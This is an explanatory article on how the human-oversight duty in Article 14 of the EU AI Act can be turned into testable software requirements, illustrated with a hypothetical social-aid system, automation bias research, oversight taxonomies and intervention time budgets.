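# Turning legal duties of human oversight into software that can be checked

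## What does the law demand when it demands human oversight?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches the system while it works and can correct or stop it. Several laws now make this a duty. The main European one is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, whose Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems effectively. Engineers have to turn such a duty into screens, permissions, logs and stop functions, and an authority or a court may later have to decide whether the result complies. Both tasks start from the wording of the law, which leaves many details unspecified.

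### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and grades AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels, from banned practices such as social scoring down to systems with minimal or no risk. The duty of human oversight applies to the second level, high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I; the Commission gives the example of an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. Or it may serve a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, asylum and access to essential public services. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

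In a hypothetical case, a software company builds a system that reads applications for social aid and proposes whether to grant each family aid and how much. A city buys the system, and a caseworker in its social office sees each proposal and decides the application. The company is the provider, meaning the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The city is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Someone who uses a system privately and non-professionally is not a deployer. The caseworker is the overseer, the natural person the city assigns to oversee the system in use. If the city had commissioned the software and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

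The oversight duties do not bind the company or the city yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities and assessment procedures not being in place on time. Both new dates are in Article 113 of the amended Act, which Holistic AI reproduces on its *Article 113* page after checking it against the EU's consolidated text.

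The Act applies to systems already in service on the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that starts using the aid system in autumn 2027 and doesn't change its design significantly therefore has until then to comply. If the city instead starts using a newly marketed system in January 2028, it must comply from the first day.

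### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The Omnibus changed the date but not the wording of Article 14. The article has five paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the consolidated version of 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while the systems are in use. A program that checks the system is not enough on its own, because a program is not a natural person. Testing before release is not enough either, because the requirement concerns the system in use.

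Under paragraph 2, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from the system's intended use or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and robustness.

Under paragraph 3, the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". There are two types, and a system may need both. The provider builds the first type into the product where technically feasible, such as a reject button in the aid system. The provider identifies the second type, but the deployer implements it. For example, the city would carry out a rule limiting how many files a caseworker handles each day.

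Paragraph 4 comes closest to a specification. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things.

Point (a) requires that overseers be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. To do this, the caseworker needs information beyond the file she is reviewing. Suppose the system handles seasonal income badly. If the company knows of the weakness, she needs to be told in advance. If nobody knows of it, she can discover it only by looking across many cases, since one application can't reveal a pattern such as an odd run of refusals in one district.

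Point (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The requirement applies in particular to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as the aid system does.

Point (c) concerns interpreting the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools. If the screen shows 0.72 next to a family's name, the caseworker has to know whether the number is a probability, a rank or a measure of the system's confidence. In a non-binding guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, recommends counterfactual explanations for this purpose, among other things. The system should be able to show what would have had to be different for a rejected family to receive aid.

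Point (d) enables overseers to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These acts happen at different times. The caseworker may decide not to use the system for an unusual family and work from the paper file instead. She may read the proposal and ignore it, or replace the proposed amount with her own. Reversal, in the ordinary sense of the word, comes later, after the city has sent the letter or paid the money, and supporting it takes much more than adding a second button to the screen.

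Point (e) is the ability to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state". Article 14 does not define that state. The idea is fairly intuitive for a machine tool but less so for the aid system, because once the software stops, applications pile up and families wait for money. AESIA wants a mechanism for immediate deactivation in every case and also mentions a business continuity plan. For the city, that plan would presumably mean having enough staff and forms to process applications by hand.

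Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a system that matches faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so a police force cannot exempt itself. This is probably the easiest requirement in Article 14 to build into software, because a program can withhold a match until two different accounts have confirmed it. It is harder to establish that the second person did not simply follow the first, and two people can still confirm a wrong match.

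### How much oversight is enough

Three expressions in the article cause most of the uncertainty. The first is "effectively", in paragraph 1. The article sets no threshold for it, so a provider cannot tell whether overseers must catch half of the wrong proposals or nearly all of them. Laux and Ruschemeier nonetheless regard effectiveness as the standard courts should use to assess the whole duty, so in their view a provider that never checks whether its measures work has not fulfilled it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, concede that "sufficient" risk reduction is hard to specify because there is no ground truth for "safe enough" and the result depends on how technical, individual and contextual factors interact.

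The law requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with risk, autonomy and context, but gives no scale. A system that drafts proposals for a caseworker with twenty minutes per file needs different measures from one that makes payments overnight, and the provider has to judge how different.

"As appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities in paragraph 4. The company might conclude that caseworkers need no stop button of their own and that one for the head of the social office is enough. That seems a fair reading, though another provider could use the same words to justify much less. Laux and Ruschemeier trace the difficulty to the Act's combination of product-safety law and fundamental-rights protection. Product-safety law assumes that harm is measurable and compares it with a baseline of acceptable risk, while the protection of fundamental rights requires weighing whether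 an interference is proportionate. An engineer can test a product against a baseline but cannot run a proportionality assessment as a test. The range of possible readings may narrow, since the amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others, and European standards bodies are drafting harmonised standards.

### What the provider enables and what the deployer assigns

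Article 14 obliges the provider to enable oversight. The people who carry it out work for somebody else, and a different article governs their side of the matter. Deployers must assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and with the necessary support, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use but remain free to organise their own resources when they implement the oversight measures. They must also monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk in the Act's sense, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. (They must keep the logs under their control as well, for at least six months as a rule.)

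The company and the city can both comply with the two articles and the harm can still happen. For example, the company may deliver a screen with clear explanations and a working reject button, and the city may appoint a trained caseworker with the authority to use it. She could still approve a refusal that rests on a misread income statement, and neither article guarantees that she would catch the error. If she had ninety files that day, one could argue that the city withheld the "necessary support", but the Act sets no caseload limit.

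The division also determines where evidence can be found. Before the city buys the company's product, a tester can check whether the explanations appear and whether the stop function works. Competence, authority and workload exist only in the social office, where they can change with a new manager or a hiring freeze, and no test of the product will reveal those changes.

Laux and Ruschemeier find the same mismatch with automation bias. They summarise psychological research that links the bias to tiredness, personality, accountability for outcomes, training, how information is presented, workload, task complexity and the social environment. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the other causes. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, which sets duties for providers. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Article 26(2) in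 light of Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. They claim only that this reading is plausible.

### Awareness of a bias and its absence

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, point (b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other psychological bias. The drafting history explains little. The phrase appeared in the Commission's draft of April 2021. A European Parliament opinion had warned, citing experiments, that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final recitals contain no such explanation.

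Point (b) requires that overseers be able to remain *aware* of the tendency. That wording matters for testing compliance because a person can be aware of a tendency and still give way to it. The caseworker may define automation bias correctly and then approve forty proposals in a row without opening a file. Conversely, a lighter workload may make her less prone to the bias without teaching her anything about it, so on a literal reading it would not count as a measure under point (b).

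Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the point as a duty to print a warning. They argue that it should require effective measures that make the bias less likely, because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective. The wording counts against this reading, since the legislature wrote "remain aware" where it could have written "avoid". Laux and Ruschemeier admit that the weak wording may reflect how little psychologists yet know about causes and remedies in high-risk uses of AI. Their reading still makes better sense of the article as a whole, and a cautious provider would plan for it, but it is an interpretation by two scholars.

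Each reading calls for a different test. If awareness is enough, an inspector can look for the warning in the interface and the training material, and perhaps question the overseers. If the bias itself must become less likely, someone has to show that overseers rely on wrong outputs less often than they otherwise would. A single bad approval will rarely prove bias, since careful people also make mistakes. Re-enacting an oversight process as an experiment after the event is slow and expensive. Standardised tests for automation bias may come one day, but the Implicit Association Test, a test for unconscious prejudice, is a discouraging precedent because psychologists still dispute what it predicts. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, such as what information the overseers received or whether the time stamps suggest inattention.

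AESIA is already more demanding than the literal reading. Its guide recommends a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In the guide's example, an aid-granting system much like the city's proposes an amount out of line with a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice, mark the error and enter the right range. Providers should supply the mode for test environments only, because in live operation it could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The guide offers this as a measure for point (b), so a public authority is treating awareness as something to observe in behaviour.

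Such a test presupposes that somebody knows the right answer. That is easy with a misread income statement, but harder in a case that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from work on hiring. A provider declares its system fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the best group's rate. The system then invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, a ratio of 75 per cent. An overseer who accepts this result has ignored the provider's threshold, but she may have good reasons. She is bound by EU non-discrimination law, which relies less on such ratios than on context. A tester who counted her decision as an error would be enforcing the provider's definition of fairness.

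The opposite failure is also possible. People who hear often enough that they trust machines too much may start to reject good outputs, and the Act contains no matching warning about this. Laux and Ruschemeier take the omission as a possible sign that the legislature prefers human error to an unnoticed shift of power to the machine. They point out that it could tempt providers to design for over-rejection, while deployers and the people affected bear the consequences. In the aid office, a suspicious caseworker might cut a family's grant that the system had correctly proposed. An official who rejects everything would get full marks on a test that contained only wrong proposals.

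One gap lies outside Article 14, in Article 6(3), which lets a provider conclude by its own assessment that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that, because of automation bias, a system meant only to support human decisions can end up making them. If a provider overlooks this and classifies its system as not high-risk, the duty to counter automation bias no longer applies.

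### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Lawyers and engineers often describe oversight by where a person stands in relation to a "loop" of automated decisions. AESIA distinguishes three levels. *Human in command* means that a person is ultimately responsible and makes the critical decisions, including whether to use the system at all. This level should always be in place. *Human in the loop* means that a person intervenes in every action before it takes effect. *Human on the loop* means that the system acts by itself and a person supervises afterwards and can reverse what it did.

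For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop, even when there are many actions. It is wary of a human on the loop because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to undo. In its aid example, a public official checks each proposed amount against the family's economic and social information, and there is enough time to wait for the official's approval.

Baum and Laux distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by her causal role in the decision. She is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution, which makes her role *constitutive*. She is on the loop if the process runs to a decision by default but she can prevent, change or override it, which makes her role *corrective*. The distinction falls between two neighbouring steps on a well-known scale of automation. At one step, the computer carries out its suggestion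 if the human approves; at the next, it carries out the suggestion unless she vetoes it within a limited time. The screens may look almost alike, but if nobody reacts, only the second system acts.

Corrective roles differ in timing. A person may watch the system live and step in (*synchronous*), review logs every week and adjust its future behaviour (*asynchronous*), or set limits in advance and revise them with experience (*anticipatory*). The city would be setting such a limit if it barred the system from proposing refusals for families with infants. Only synchronous supervision can still change the individual decision. A nightly review of proposals before the letters go out counts as synchronous in this scheme, whatever the delay, because the decisions have not yet taken effect.

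On this basis, Baum and Laux classify oversight under Article 14 as corrective. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the task and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. They therefore argue that well-organised supervision from outside may protect people better than the formal presence of a human in each decision, which many read the EU's data-protection rule on automated decisions as requiring.

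The conflict with AESIA is smaller than it looks, because AESIA and the taxonomy mean different things by "on the loop". AESIA means correction after the fact, so its worry about irreversible harm does not apply to a supervisor who can stop a payment before it leaves. The taxonomy's criticism is of empty approval, which AESIA does not recommend either, since its guide combines approval with training and forced errors. They do differ over the caseworker who has to approve every file. Her approval is the form of oversight AESIA recommends, but for Baum and Laux it makes her a working part of the process, and whether she also oversees that process is a separate question. She can do both, but then she is checking work she contributed to. Years of reading the system's proposals may also have taught her to see need the way the system scores it, which leaves her less independent judgement to check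 it with.

The text of Article 14 does not settle the matter. The two-person rule in paragraph 5 is a gate by any definition, and point (b) singles out systems that make recommendations while a human decides. Both fit AESIA's position better. But paragraph 5 applies "in addition" to the general measures, and Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. Neither side offers measurements to support its position. The claim that corrective supervision can protect better is a conceptual argument, and AESIA states a reason for preferring approval.

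For the city, the practical difference is staffing. Under AESIA's recommendation, a trained caseworker with an approval button would be enough. Baum and Laux suggest layers of oversight where one person has to hold both roles, so to satisfy them the city would be wise to add someone who looks for patterns across all applications, does not decide any herself, and has the authority to switch the system off.

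## How does a legal duty become a requirement that can be tested?

Software engineers work from requirements, which state what a system or the people around it must do. Each requirement needs an acceptance criterion, a stated and observable condition for judging whether the requirement is met. Article 14 lists abilities that overseers must have, but it provides neither requirements of this kind nor acceptance criteria. The company that builds the aid system has to work out which functions, working conditions and tests follow from those abilities.

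In the invented example of the aid office, the city receives 10,000 applications a month and employs 8 caseworkers, who each work 20 days a month for 7.5 hours a day. The system makes a proposal for every application, and 5 per cent of the proposals, or 500 a month, are wrong. Each caseworker handles 62.5 applications a day, about three of which have wrong proposals. If she does nothing else all day, she has 7.2 minutes per application.

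### Which sentences of a law concern software

Laws rarely address software directly. They regulate how people and organisations behave, whereas software requirements record what users need and what the technology allows. *Vision for an Artefact-based Approach to Regulatory Requirements Engineering* (2021) traces the main difficulties of translating laws into requirements to this difference. In *From Regulation to Requirements*, Nair and Anish (2026) give an example from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, under which people have a right to the erasure of their personal data "without undue delay". The clause does not mention software, but an engineer has to derive a function from it, such that the system deletes a person's data once somebody has approved the request. The engineer also has to derive a time limit, for which the clause gives no number.

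Nair and Anish point out that whether a clause imposes a legal obligation is a separate question from whether it implies some observable behaviour of software. Article 26, for example, obliges the city to assign competent overseers, but the city fulfils that obligation mainly through hiring and training. The only software requirement that follows from it might be a permission check that keeps untrained staff out of the approval screen.

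Attempts to translate law into requirements systematically are older than the AI Act. *Theory of Regulatory Compliance for Requirements Engineering* (2010) describes early proposals to write law as a logical theory or as rules that a computer can process. It also describes a later method by Antón and Breaux, in which an analyst rewrites legal text in restricted sentences and then models the rights, obligations, actors and constraints in them. According to *Legal Requirements Analysis* (2023), engineers still have to build such models in close collaboration with legal experts.

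Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) developed repeatable rules for extracting requirements from the AI Act in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*. They took the smallest numbered units in Articles 8 to 15 and split them further wherever another "shall", "must" or "may" introduced a new statement, which gave them 111 candidates. They then removed Article 8, which adds no duty of its own, along with permissions, rules for bodies such as the Commission, and sentences that only introduce a list. Most of the remaining 87 requirements concern processes and documentation, and only a minority directly address risks specific to AI.

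Under these rules, a list item takes its subject and verb from the sentence that introduces the list, so point (d) of Article 14(4) counts as a separate requirement. Because it has only one "shall", it stays a single requirement, although it covers four different acts: not using the system, disregarding its output, overriding the output and reversing the output. The aid system needs different functions for these acts, so an engineer has to split the point into smaller requirements.

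Language models can do some of the work of turning legal text into requirements. Nair and Anish had GPT-5 select the clauses of the AI Act that imply software behaviour and derive requirements from them. Human evaluators gave the results 4.45 out of 5 for completeness but only 3.54 for correctness, which suggests that such output is a useful draft but needs careful checking. They also instructed the model not to interpret the law when selecting clauses, so someone else has to decide what "effectively" means.

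None of these methods is proven. In *A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering*, Ruohonen (2025) found that researchers often describe legal requirements as vague, complex and laborious to implement, but offer little empirical evidence for this and don't properly define the term. They also disagree on whether legal requirements are functional or non-functional.

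### Open texture

Better drafting could remove only part of the vagueness, because one of its two sources is language itself. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the term *open texture* to describe how a general rule has a core of clear cases and an edge where its meaning is uncertain. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric scooter. Definitions do not end the problem, because every definition has unclear cases of its own. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains that, in Hart's account, precedents gradually settle the cases at the edge.

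Legislators also use vague wording deliberately. They choose words such as "reasonable" and "fair" to leave courts some discretion in individual cases, according to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025). "Effectively" and "commensurate" in Article 14 presumably serve the same purpose. The article has to cover both a robot in an operating theatre and the aid office, and a number that suited one would not work for the other.

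An engineer can test the settled part of a duty without waiting for a court. If the aid system offered no way to depart from a proposal, it would fail point (d) on any sensible reading. Where the duty's meaning is unsettled, the engineer has to choose a value and write down the reasons. Courts have resolved few of these questions so far because the duties do not apply yet.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that even where a legal balancing exercise has no provable answer, its structure may be verifiable, for instance whether the argument addresses every required factor. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with three factors: risk, level of autonomy and context of use. A reviewer, or perhaps a program, could check that the company discusses all three for each measure. This would catch a file that ignores the caseworkers' workload altogether, but not a bad argument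 that mentions all three factors.

Developers may mistake a numerical requirement for the law itself. If a company writes that a caseworker must be able to override a proposal in two clicks, that number is only the company's interpretation of the law, and a court can disregard it if it finds the oversight ineffective.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

"Effectively" is too broad to test directly, so it helps to ask what an overseer needs to be effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They regard an overseer as effective only if she meets four conditions.

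An effective human overseer needs *causal power*, which means that her actions can change the system or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or if the office ignores her entries by default. She needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation, including the risk and the action that would reduce it. She needs *self-control*, the ability to choose any available action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, as can a job too dull for any normal person to stay attentive. She also needs *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. A racist official who uses the override function against applicants of colour may satisfy the other three conditions, but his oversight is still ineffective.

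Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. This has a consequence for the aid office. If a caseworker could not have discovered a misread payslip in 7.2 minutes, she lacked epistemic access and was not morally responsible for missing it. (They warn against treating their account as a definition of legal responsibility.)

The conditions fit Article 14 fairly well. Sterz and colleagues match points (a) and (c), on understanding the system and its output, with epistemic access. They match points (d) and (e), on overriding and stopping, with causal power and self-control. They match point (b), on automation bias, with epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions are the only condition with little direct equivalent in the text, because the law concerns what people do.

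The comparison also reveals gaps in the article. Point (c) covers interpreting the output, but paragraph 4 never mentions the input. A caseworker who sees only "refuse aid" cannot discover that the system misread a payslip. An engineer who starts from epistemic access will soon conclude that the screen must show the payslip, but one who follows the five points literally might not.

A program cannot test an overseer's intentions, but an inspector can look for circumstances that distort them. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates and also watch for unfairness. A monthly target for closed files could put a caseworker in a similar conflict, and an inspector could easily find that target in the office's rules.

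These definitions still contain vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues chose them deliberately, because an insulin pump and an aid office need different degrees of knowledge and control. They also leave open how much effectiveness is enough. Their account divides one large question into four smaller ones that are easier to investigate, but the company still has to work out its own numerical thresholds.

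### The organisation around the overseer

One caseworker cannot satisfy every condition alone. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a *task layer*, where people and the AI system do the work, from an *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene. Each layer includes people, technology and an organisation. The terms describe roles, so the same caseworker may decide applications in the task layer and correct proposals in the oversight layer.

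Oversight can require several layers. In the aid office, a caseworker who corrects one family's proposal provides *real-time* oversight. A colleague who compares refusals across districts and asks the company to repair the model provides *systemic* oversight. An official who enforces legal and contractual duties would provide *compliance* oversight. In every layer, overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

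Gaube and colleagues also list what can go wrong in monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires that overseers have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that a suitable action is feasible. These preconditions are more useful to an engineer than the word "monitor" because each points to a different remedy. If the payslip is missing from the screen, the company has to change the interface. If it is on the screen but nobody looks at it, training or a lighter workload may help more.

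Gaube and colleagues tried the framework's documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each rely on the other. This suggests that the template can help find flaws in a plan, but it does not show that oversight works better afterwards.

The two accounts differ in a way that matters for testing. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by the state of the overseer, so an inspector can check most of it before anything goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues define it as making harm less likely and less severe, which has to be shown by comparing outcomes. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition. Overseers may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either one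 alone. The company has to decide which of these it is promising, since a system could pass a test for the first and fail one for the third.

### From the duty to the test

With these concepts, an engineer can work from Article 14 towards a test in six steps. She first establishes who owes what to whom, and when. Under point (d), the company must deliver to the city a system that lets overseers depart from its output. The city's duty to assign suitable overseers begins once it uses the system. It also matters where in the process overseers can intervene. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into guiding questions, including whether oversight takes place after each critical step or only at the end. The aid system reads documents, calculates income and then proposes an amount, so a caseworker who sees only the amount cannot see whether a document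 was misread two steps earlier.

The second step is a risk scenario, a short account of how harm would come about. For example, a mother earns most of her income from summer work in a hotel. The system treats her August payslip as typical of the whole year and proposes a refusal. The caseworker approves it, the letter goes out that evening, and at the end of the month the family cannot pay the rent. This account contains a cause, a wrong output and a deadline, which the phrase "risks to fundamental rights" does not. The reaction time frame is the time between the first sign of a problem and the harm that intervention should prevent. Here it runs from when the proposal appears to the day the rent is due. The caseworker can stop the letter until it goes out that evening, but after that she can only reverse the decision.

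Third, the engineer states the ability that would have prevented the harm. The caseworker must be able to notice that the payslip and the yearly income do not match, and to replace the refusal with her own decision in time. The engineer can use the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues as a checklist. An override button gives her causal power, but she also needs to see the payslip, have enough time and energy to read it, and have no reason to prefer a quick approval.

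The fourth step is to write the requirements. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) divides them into system-side and human-side ones and derives both from obstacles. Analysts set an oversight goal, assign it to particular roles and ask what could prevent those people from achieving it. If caseworkers have to go through three menus to reach the payslip, the company should display it next to the calculated income. If caseworkers do not know that the system handles seasonal work badly, they need training. If a manager has to countersign every override, the city may have to change its rules.

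Each requirement should commit the system to one behaviour. Schnitzer and colleagues take five components of a requirement from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for requirements engineering, and these components also help in writing one. For example, when a caseworker enters a different amount (condition), the system (subject) shall (modal verb) put that amount into the letter and the payment order (action) before either leaves the office (constraint).

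The fifth step is to write the acceptance criterion, which must specify what a tester should do and observe. "Caseworkers can override proposals easily" would not qualify, because two testers could watch the same caseworker and disagree about "easily". The last step is to name the evidence, such as a test report, an extract from the oversight record or a staff roster. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German technology association, points out that the provider's assessment of its oversight measures belongs in the technical documentation under the Act. Naming the evidence for each requirement from the start therefore saves the company work.

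For point (d), the procedure could produce these three requirements:

| Part of point (d) | Requirement | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Not use or disregard | The system shall let a caseworker decide any application without opening or accepting the proposal. | In 50 test applications, caseworkers leave the proposal closed, enter their own decision and complete the case without a manager's permission. |
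| Override | When a caseworker enters a different outcome or amount, the system shall use her entry in the letter and the payment order. | In 50 test applications, every letter and payment order matches her entry, and the oversight record contains both the proposal and her decision. |
| Reverse | When an authorised caseworker withdraws a decision that has taken effect, the system shall stop outstanding payments under it and prepare a corrected decision. | In 50 test cases, no payment under the old decision goes out after the withdrawal, and a corrected letter is ready within one working day. |

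The company chose all the numbers. A test report can serve as evidence for the first requirement, and a test report together with the record can serve as evidence for the second. The company can't complete the third test on its own because the money passes through the city's payment system. No requirement can make every harm reversible. If the city wrongly refuses a family aid and they lose their flat, paying the aid later won't restore it.

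### What the table leaves out

If all eight caseworkers approved every proposal without reading it, the system would still pass the three tests, and the office would issue 500 wrong decisions every month. Point (d) requires that overseers be able "to decide" to depart from the output in a particular situation, but the table covers only what the system does after a caseworker has decided. In the terms of Gaube and colleagues, the table establishes that intervention is feasible, but not that the caseworker has, notices and understands the relevant information.

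One reason she might not is lack of time. If a careful check takes 12 minutes, the eight caseworkers can carry out 300 a day, or 6,000 a month, and the other 4,000 applications go through without a careful check. Checking all 10,000 would take 14 caseworkers. The city could set an organisational requirement, such as a limit of 37 applications a day for each caseworker, and an inspector could check the limit against the roster. But a caseworker who has 12 minutes for each application may still spend 10 of them on something else.

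The table also omits authority, except for the rule about the manager's permission. Sterz and colleagues observe that people who must report every override may avoid overriding if they think they could not explain it well. The same duty may also make them more attentive, so the company cannot assume that removing it would improve oversight. The office could meet every criterion in the table on the day of the test and start discouraging overrides a week later.

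The company could try to close the gap by setting a criterion for the caseworkers' own performance, such as changing or rejecting at least 80 per cent of wrong proposals in a test. If they also caught 80 per cent in daily work, 100 wrong decisions a month would remain. Article 14 does not indicate whether that is acceptable, and a sound test of this kind needs much more than a percentage. The words "in any particular situation" leave a smaller gap, because fifty test applications are only a sample. The system might still prevent caseworkers from rejecting a proposal in a rare case that nobody thought to include, such as an applicant without an identity number.

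### Three published translations compared

European standards bodies have drafted a standard for human oversight, numbered prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published an English version on 7 August 2026, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the clause titles. VDE still expected in February that human oversight would share Part 1 of the series with logging and transparency, but it has its own part in the new draft.

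The titles follow an order similar to the six steps. They begin with identifying risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, and selecting and documenting measures, and they end with the instructions for use and the technical documentation. One clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and another is titled "Overload and conflict". The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, and has separate clauses for measures that the deployer implements.

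AESIA, by contrast, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and assigns measures to each. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) provides the third translation. It arranges the Act's duties under eleven headings, seven of them taken from older EU ethics guidelines, and attaches verification methods to each. A method is either a *control*, which provides assurance through procedures, documents and organisational safeguards, or a *test*, which empirically evaluates how the system behaves.

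The three treat point (d) differently. The draft standard comes closest to the table above, since it has separate clauses for "Disregard", "Override" and "Reverse" under functional requirements, and a fourth for the transition to a safe state. AESIA addresses the whole point with one measure, the choice between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The deployer makes this choice, and the provider builds the mechanisms for it. AESIA usefully adds that the system should record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. Buscemi and colleagues include a method for manual override, in which the assessor confirms that an operator can take control at any time. They do not mention reversing a decision after it has taken effect in any of their methods under human oversight.

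The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing, while AESIA proposes its forced-error mode. The seven oversight methods of Buscemi and colleagues do not mention the bias. Three of them concern consent, user preferences and the option to switch AI functions off, none of which appears in Article 14. Even a short summary can change the duty. VDE lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure, so a company that copied this wording into its specification would be promising more than the awareness in point (b).

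The approaches to evidence differ as well. AESIA's guide ends with a list of 32 items of documentation, four of which concern the choice of loop and the interruption of the system. An office could have all four of these documents and manuals without any caseworker ever having overridden a proposal. The guide makes the deployer responsible for acceptance tests but sets no pass conditions for point (d). Buscemi and colleagues classify all seven of their methods for human oversight as controls, but five of their seven methods for robustness as tests. This difference probably reflects the state of the field more than Article 14, because an assessor could easily try out an override function instead of reading about it. Buscemi and colleagues describe their mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, so tests could be added.

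The draft standard gives the company the best outline of the functions it has to build. However, its clause titles do not include thresholds. "Testing for automation bias", for example, could mean a demanding experiment or a short questionnaire. Until a final standard settles such matters, the company has to set its own acceptance criteria. It should link each criterion to the relevant words of Article 14, so that if the standard or a court later gives "reverse" a different meaning, the engineers can find the affected requirements and tests.

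## Which software designs let a person intervene in time?

A working override doesn't help a family if the caseworker discovers the error after the family has lost their flat. Software designs for oversight differ mainly in what happens to a case while the overseer is still reading it and what happens if she never gets to it.

### The time budget

An engineer can start by adding up how long an intervention takes. The overseer has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act, all within the reaction time frame:

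*time to detect + time to decide + time to act ≤ reaction time frame*

The time to detect includes any time the case waits before someone looks at it. The time to act runs until the action takes effect, and design cannot always shorten it. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law governs the halting of technology, Perez (2026) points out that no rule can change how long a train needs to brake, because physics determines it.

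Suppose the aid office's software posts the day's proposals at 8:30 and the letters leave at 18:00. The caseworker then has 570 minutes to stop the mistaken refusal of the mother who works summers in a hotel. The file may wait 400 minutes in her list. She then needs 10 minutes to notice that the August payslip does not represent the whole year, 2 to decide and 3 to enter the right amount. That takes 415 minutes in total and leaves 155 to spare. The engineer should use 18:00, when the letters leave, as the deadline rather than the day the rent is due.

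An automated insulin pump allows much less time. Gaube and colleagues describe pumps for people with type 1 diabetes that read a glucose sensor and adjust the background supply of insulin by themselves, often while the wearer sleeps. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a pump delivers too much one night, and the wearer's blood sugar becomes dangerously low 30 minutes after the first sign of trouble. The alarm sounds after 10 minutes, she needs another 10 to wake up and test her blood, and the sugar she eats takes 15 to work, for a total of 35 minutes, five more than she has. An approval gate wouldn't solve the problem, because if the pump made an adjustment every five minutes, she would have to approve 96 of them in an eight-hour night.

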